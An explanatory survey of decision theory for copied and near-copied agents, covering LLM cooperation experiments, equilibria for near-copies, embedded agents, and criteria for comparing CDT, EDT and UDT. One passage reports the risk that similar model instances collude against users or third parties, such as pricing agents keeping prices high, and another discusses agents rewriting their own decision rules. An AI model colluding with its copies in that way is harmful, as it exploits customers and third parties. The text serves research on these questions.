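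When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

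In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability b that the partner would make the same choice. Most of these models assumed that a partner that didn't match would defect, in which case cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50%. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did, in which case defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b) and the threshold rises to 75%. Models mostly cooperated because they expected to score more themselves, and seldom gave the total benefit to both players as a reason.

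In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested whether models cooperate with a copy because it is the same model or because it will choose the same way. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, they found that the second reason explained the cooperation. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. This fits EDT better than any special concern for copies. However, some model families responded in opposite ways when told to be "rational", so a developer can't assume that a result for one family will apply to another.

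Researchers have also asked models directly about Newcomb-like problems. In 2025, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of such questions and found that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably. Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu and colleagues. A model's opinion about a puzzle may not predict how it will act when doing a task, but the trend gives no reason to expect more capable models to treat their copies' choices as independent.

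These results are weak evidence about how real copies would behave. In the main experiment by Kundu and colleagues, the similarity score was a number in the prompt that the models could not check. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent that reasoned well about linked decisions would ignore such a score, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

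The models also overestimated how alike they were. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the similarity scores were low and the models almost always defected, averaging 1.02 points. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher similarity scores and averaged 1.62 points. They did better partly because they believed they were more alike than their answers showed, and a partner that didn't share this belief could have exploited them.

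*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared models' internal representations and found that models with more similar representations cooperated more with each other. One of its games, in which a player guesses a partner's secret word from a one-word hint, covered 529 ordered pairs of models. Similar models may do well at this game simply because they associate the same hints with the same words, without reasoning about their similarity.

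Cooperation between instances can harm other people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. For example, if two rival shops use the same model to set their prices, each instance might keep its price high because it predicts that the other will do the same.

### A theory for near-copies

Most of the decision theories discussed so far were designed either for copies that certainly decide alike or for agents that decide independently. Kundu and colleagues propose a standard that covers the cases in between. Suppose everyone follows the same policy, and one agent considers switching to another. The agent assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current policy. The current policy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise the agent's expected payoff on that assumption. When b = 0, this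 is the ordinary equilibrium of game theory, in which each agent takes the others' behaviour as given. When b = 1, a policy is an equilibrium only if no other policy would give a higher expected payoff if everyone followed it.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium once b is more than 1/2. In general, each agent loses at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) in an equilibrium compared with the best shared policy, where n is the number of agents and R is the difference between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If R is 3 and b is 0.95, the most each agent can lose is 0.15 with two agents and about 1.11 with ten. Small differences between instances can therefore matter much more in a large group, though these figures are only upper limits. For some games and values of b, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

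This standard takes b as given, but a real agent would have to work it out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns how similar it is to others. This "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its actions can then be evidence about other agents, and vice versa.

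Suppose an agent is about to play a single prisoner's dilemma with a partner it will never meet again. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses: its partner runs the same program and always makes the same choice, or its partner chooses by tossing a fair coin. If q is the probability of the first hypothesis, cooperating is worth 1 + q and defecting is worth 2 − q, so at q = 1/2 the agent is indifferent. Now suppose no one tells the agent whether its partner is a copy, but it first sees how the partner chose in an earlier, unrelated situation that it has also faced. If their choices matched, q rises to 2/3, and cooperating is worth 1.67, against 1.33 for defecting. If they didn't match, q falls to 0 and the agent should defect.

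In the general theory, agents can be alike because they come from the same source, as instances of one model do, or because they found similar solutions to similar problems. The theory also gives a reason to expect some similarity from the start, because it assigns higher prior probabilities to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents have a shorter combined description than two unrelated ones, since much of the first agent's description can be reused for the second.

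The guarantees require the agent to give some probability to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. If one agent adds the other's policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change. The other agent then has to consider that new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an idealised predictor can meet the condition while considering every universe a computer could simulate. Practical systems can at best approximate this predictor.

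When the condition holds, the agents' policies approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to others'. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent tries. For example, two copies that always defect may never learn that if one cooperated, the other would too.

In a follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on large pretrained models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. Their explanation is that each agent inferred from past behaviour that its partner was similar, and so took its own inclination to cooperate as a sign that the partner would too.

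The theory doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. An embedded agent treats its choice as evidence about its partner's, but a causal decision theorist could accept all the agent's predictions and still defect. Because embedded agents update on what they observe before they choose, they may also be vulnerable to bets like Conitzer's. Those bets worked because Beauty's choices were linked across rooms she could tell apart, and near-copies' choices are usually linked across situations they can tell apart.

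## What a more general theory should preserve

Slepnev's requirements for a theory that covers copied agents, together with ideas from Armstrong and Dai, suggest five conditions. The theory should agree with Bayesian expected utility where nobody copies or predicts the agent. It should also be reflectively consistent, protect the agent from sure losses, give the same answer when the same problem is described differently, and separate beliefs from values in a usable way.

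### Agreement with Bayesian expected utility

A general theory should recommend the same acts as the standard theory when an agent remembers everything it has observed and done, and its decision rule affects the world only through its own acts. In the standard theory, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and picks the act with the highest expected utility at each step. The second condition excludes cases with predictors and the case of the ten people who share a charity, since both can cause problems even for an agent with a perfect memory.

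Choosing a whole policy in advance meets this condition. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the barometer falls on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Someone who chooses a policy before looking at the barometer compares what each act would add to the total:

| | Carry | Leave |
|---|---|---|
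| Barometer falls (probability 0.66) | 0.66 × 5 = 3.3 | 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Barometer doesn't fall (probability 0.34) | 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 | 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 |

The best policy is to carry the umbrella only if the barometer falls. Someone who waits for the reading and updates compares 5 with about 1.8 after a fall, and 5 with about 8.2 otherwise. These are the same figures divided by 0.66 and 0.34, and dividing both sides by the same positive number can't change which is larger.

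Longer problems work the same way. The probability of reaching a decision point is the product of the probabilities of outside events and of the agent's own earlier acts. With perfect recall, the agent has done the same things on the way to every point in an information set, so its own acts multiply the probability of each point by the same factor. That factor cancels out when the agent calculates how likely it is to be at each point. Perfect recall also means that no path crosses the set twice. The agent can therefore find the best policy by working backwards from its last decisions. The absent-minded driver can't do this, because he must continue past the first exit to reach the second, which adds an extra factor of p.

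Economists often argue in the other direction, using plans to justify updating. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one made, the primary justification for Bayesian updating. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms. If updating is valuable mainly because it helps an agent carry out good plans, the driver has little reason to insist on updating when it leads away from a good plan.

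In Dai's urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI chooses a policy and ends up making Bayesian predictions. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability q that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below 0. The AI looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls.

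Suppose the first two balls are red. Of the 252 possible orders of colours, 56 begin this way. The third ball is red in 21 of these and white in 35. The prediction after two reds therefore adds

21 log₂ q + 35 log₂(1 − q)

to the total over all orders, which is highest at q = 21/56 = 3/8. A Bayesian would say the same, because three of the eight remaining balls are red. The AI never has to rule out the other 196 orders. It doesn't make this prediction in any of them, so they add the same amount whatever q is.

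In Dai's sample run, the AI's ten predictions scored a total of −7.98. Any order of colours would have produced the same total, because the probabilities the AI assigns to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252. Predicting 0.5 every time would have scored −10.

The agreement can end when a predictor is involved. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin in *Understanding Trust*. Every degree of bias is initially equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real toss. If the real toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. After ten practice flips that all land heads, the chance of heads on the real toss is 11/12.

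Suppose the predictor considers what the agent would do after those same ten flips. Paying then has an expected value of 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should use the evidence and refuse. But the predictor might average over all the practice flips the agent could have seen, weighted by their prior probabilities. A policy of paying after ten heads then raises the agent's reward in every world where the real toss lands tails, including those with different practice flips. On average, the policy gains ½ × $100 = $50 and loses about $9.17 for each time the agent sees ten heads, so the agent should pay, however strongly the flips suggest that the coin favours heads. UDT therefore treats evidence as a Bayesian would when the predictor takes the same evidence into account.

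Some people would reject the condition because they think the standard theory is wrong even for a single agent. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer known chances. If they learn that the ball isn't yellow, both choices become a choice between red and black. To carry out their plans, they must then prefer red in the first choice and black in the second, even though the remaining possibilities are the same in both.

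Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that preferences of this kind must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen matters. Someone who finds such preferences reasonable could accept the weaker condition that the general theory should match the right theory for a single agent, whatever that is.

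### Reflective consistency

An agent that can rewrite its decision rule should never strictly prefer the rewritten version when it judges the options by its current rule. Otherwise an AI might remove properties its designers had tested. Demski and colleagues say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. They think of this as trust between an agent at one moment and the same agent at another.

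In one model, a policy assigns an act to every possible observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they fix how the agent will respond to other observations. Each self-modifying act has a sham version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits.

An agent using UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, can't strictly prefer to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, which the agent has already compared with the rest. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent does all its thinking in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

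UDT1 chooses one act at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail the test. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it will press red the second time, pressing red now has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green has an expected value of $1. It would gain more by rewriting its second response to green and pressing green now, which would earn it $10.

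Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1 has no strict preference for self-modification under these assumptions:

- A self-modifying act changes the response to only one other observation, and can't install another self-modification.
- It is worth as much as its sham version would be if the agent were already going to respond in the new way.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1 when it makes the other observation, although it may not know what it will do.
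- It is certain that the response UDT1 would pick there also belongs to the best pair of acts for the two observations.
- Supposing only that it will give the response from the best pair, whatever that is, it expects at least as much as from the best pair it can name.

The proof treats rewriting a later response as choosing a pair of acts, one for now and one for later. By the last three assumptions, the agent already expects to do as well as the best such pair if it leaves the later choice alone, so it has nothing to gain by rewriting the later response.

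The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and present the results as sketches. If the agent has limited time to think, its prior is also a problem. Its earliest beliefs about mathematics could be almost anything, and so could the policy that looks best by those beliefs.

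An agent can also pass the test and do badly, like the driver who had no reason to replace a program that gave 4/9. No rule can pass in every environment, because someone could pay agents to abandon whichever rule they had.

With several agents, there may be no set of policies that they would all keep. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. Suppose she scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If everyone chooses at random, she scores a quarter of the time, but she could score half the time by always choosing left. The goalkeeper should then always dive left, so she should switch to the right, and so on.

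### No sure loss

An agent that accepts a set of offers one by one should not end up worse off in every possible case than if it had refused them all. This requirement applies only when the person making the offers knows no more than the agent, since anyone can lose to a better-informed bookmaker. That restriction is hard to apply when the bookmaker has the same facts but has done more calculation. Logical induction, a theory of mathematical uncertainty that Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, requires only that nobody can exploit the agent *easily*.

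An agent that follows the best policy avoids sure losses if its model includes all the offers, because it can refuse every offer, and refusing them all is better than any policy that loses in every case.

Choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it weakens the argument that an agent must satisfy the independence axiom to avoid losing money. In Machina's example, a mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than give it to either child outright, which violates the axiom. Suppose her son wins the toss. If she considers only what can still happen, she would rather toss again than give him the treat, and would pay a penny to do so. The same is true after every toss, so a trader could charge her pennies forever. But if she plans at the start to toss once and obey the result, and keeps to that plan, both children get a fair chance and she loses no money.

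Dai made a similar point in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, arguing that the usual exploitation argument seems to assume an agent that violates independence but still tries to maximise expected utility. Dai thought that an agent generally needs circular preferences to be exploitable in this way, and an agent can violate independence without having them. Even an agent with circular preferences could refuse to complete the circle if it compared whole plans first, although it might struggle to choose one.

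The protection depends on how good the plan is. The agent needs an opportunity to make the plan, and an unexpected offer may require a new one. With copies, it also matters whose losses count, because two selfish copies can each make a sensible bet that leaves the pair worse off. Armstrong objects that the usual betting arguments about Sleeping Beauty rely on an unstated assumption about how the agents at different wakings value one another. The condition is therefore most convincing for copies that share one goal.

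### Invariance under relabelling and redescription

Swapping the names of two copies should swap what the theory prescribes for them and change nothing else. More generally, the theory should follow Armstrong's rule about irrelevant inside details, under which only the possible combinations of decisions and their utilities matter. Without a condition like this, an AI's behaviour could depend on how a programmer happened to describe its situation.

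CDT violates the more general condition when copies must decide alike. In the example of the two programs, each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, and CDT recommends taking the thousand. If the first option instead gave the million to the program that chose it, the two possible results would be the same as before, but CDT would recommend the million. Its recommendation changes because the payoffs differ in cases where the programs choose differently, even though those cases can't happen.

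A causal decision theorist would reject the condition, because on their view a choice should take exactly those cases into account. Conitzer's coloured rooms are harder for evidential decision theorists to dismiss. If Beauty follows EDT with halving, seeing whether her room is white or black leads her to buy a losing ticket, even though she acts the same way in both rooms.

To support the rule that a problem's history is irrelevant, Armstrong imagines that Sleeping Beauty takes a second drug. It makes her forget her life before Monday, but she keeps her preferences and her knowledge of the experiment. Someone then offers to restore her old memories, for a price, while she makes her decision. Intuitively, she shouldn't pay, because nothing in those memories could help her decide.

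### Separating beliefs from values

Finally, a more general theory should still let us describe an agent's preferences with a probability function over possible worlds and a utility function over outcomes, and correct the probabilities without changing the utilities. Dai points out that people think of beliefs, more than values, as right or wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that serves humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" relies on this distinction. The AI would work out what people would want if their false beliefs were replaced with true ones, while treating their values with much more respect.

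The separation depends on the independence axiom, which lets an agent value each possible world on its own and then take a weighted average. Dai illustrates this with three boxes. Two are free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third costs a penny and contains whichever fruit a coin toss selects. For an expected utility maximiser who cares only about fruit and money, the third box is worth an average of the other two, minus a penny, so it can't be the best choice. But the utility function in Dai's original UDT applies to lists of possible histories, so an agent could prefer getting an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other. No combination of a probability for heads and values for the two fruits could produce that preference.

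A reader objected that ordinary preferences violate independence, since whether someone wants a Nintendo or a PlayStation depends on which console their game is for. Dai replied that a console and a game are parts of one world, so they don't count as separate outcomes. The same is true of two running copies, so an agent can care about the combination of what happens to them without violating independence.

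Copying can also make it hard to infer an agent's credences from its bets. If Beauty pays up to £2/3 for a coupon that pays £1 on tails, she may be a thirder, or she may be a halfer who counts the profit from both wakings.

This matters to anyone who wants to correct a program's beliefs. Suppose a program gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts both copies' profits. An engineer convinced by the argument for thirding changes the probability to 2/3. The program will now pay up to 80p, because ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x is positive for any price x below 0.8. At 75p, it would lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. The new belief may be defensible, but it doesn't suit a program that counts both copies' profits.

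Slepnev has described the weights that UDT gives to possible worlds as "degrees of caring", which makes even these weights sound more like values than beliefs. Dai wondered whether the separation between beliefs and values was an accident of human evolution. A designer can keep much of its usefulness by treating the probability of a coin toss as a belief and the weight given to each copy as a value. An overseer could then correct the probability the program assigns to the coin toss without changing the weights it gives its copies.

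### Where the conditions conflict

Reflective consistency can require an agent to care about a problem's history. Suppose two agents could each hand over $100. One has just lost the toss in counterfactual mugging, and the other has met a stranger who asks for the money. All either agent can still cause is the loss of $100. UDT recommends paying the predictor and refusing the stranger, since an agent that would refuse the predictor would have wanted to rewrite itself before the toss. If invariance means that only the remaining possibilities matter, an agent can't satisfy both invariance and reflective consistency. Armstrong's version of invariance avoids this conflict by treating the toss and the prediction as part of the problem.

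A strict rule that relabelling the copies must leave their policy unchanged can lower their payoffs even without a predictor. Dai's two numbered copies each get $10 if they choose different letters. Under the strict rule, they can't use their numbers to coordinate, so each can expect at most $5. An agent bound by this rule would rewrite itself before being copied. A workable version has to allow an arbitrary choice between equally good policies, as long as every copy chooses the same policy.

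None of the four main theories fully meets all five conditions. Anthropic decision theory shares most of UDT's strengths, but Armstrong thinks that selfish agents who could redefine selfishness would want to do so.

| | CDT with thirding | EDT with halving | UDT1.1 | Anthropic decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Bayesian expected utility | Yes: with perfect recall, thirding is ordinary updating | Yes, unless an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause | Yes: the best policy and step-by-step choice coincide | Yes: it uses ordinary probabilities when there is nobody to link with |
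| Reflective consistency | No: it would rewrite itself before a Newcomb prediction | No: it would commit in advance to paying in counterfactual mugging | Yes, if the world responds only to behaviour | Yes for copies with one goal, but selfish agents would change their goals |
| No sure loss | Yes for simple bets whose payoffs add up | No: it loses in the coloured rooms | Yes, if its model includes every offer | Yes for identical copies with one goal |
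| Invariance | No: it considers combinations of acts that can't occur | No: a visible wall colour can change its answer | Yes, apart from arbitrary choices between equally good policies | Yes for identical copies, by assumption |
| Separation of beliefs from values | Partly: location probabilities can depend on the agent's policy | Partly: its choices can also fit CDT with thirding | Only if it values each possible world separately | Yes for beliefs about the world, with the weights on copies treated as values |
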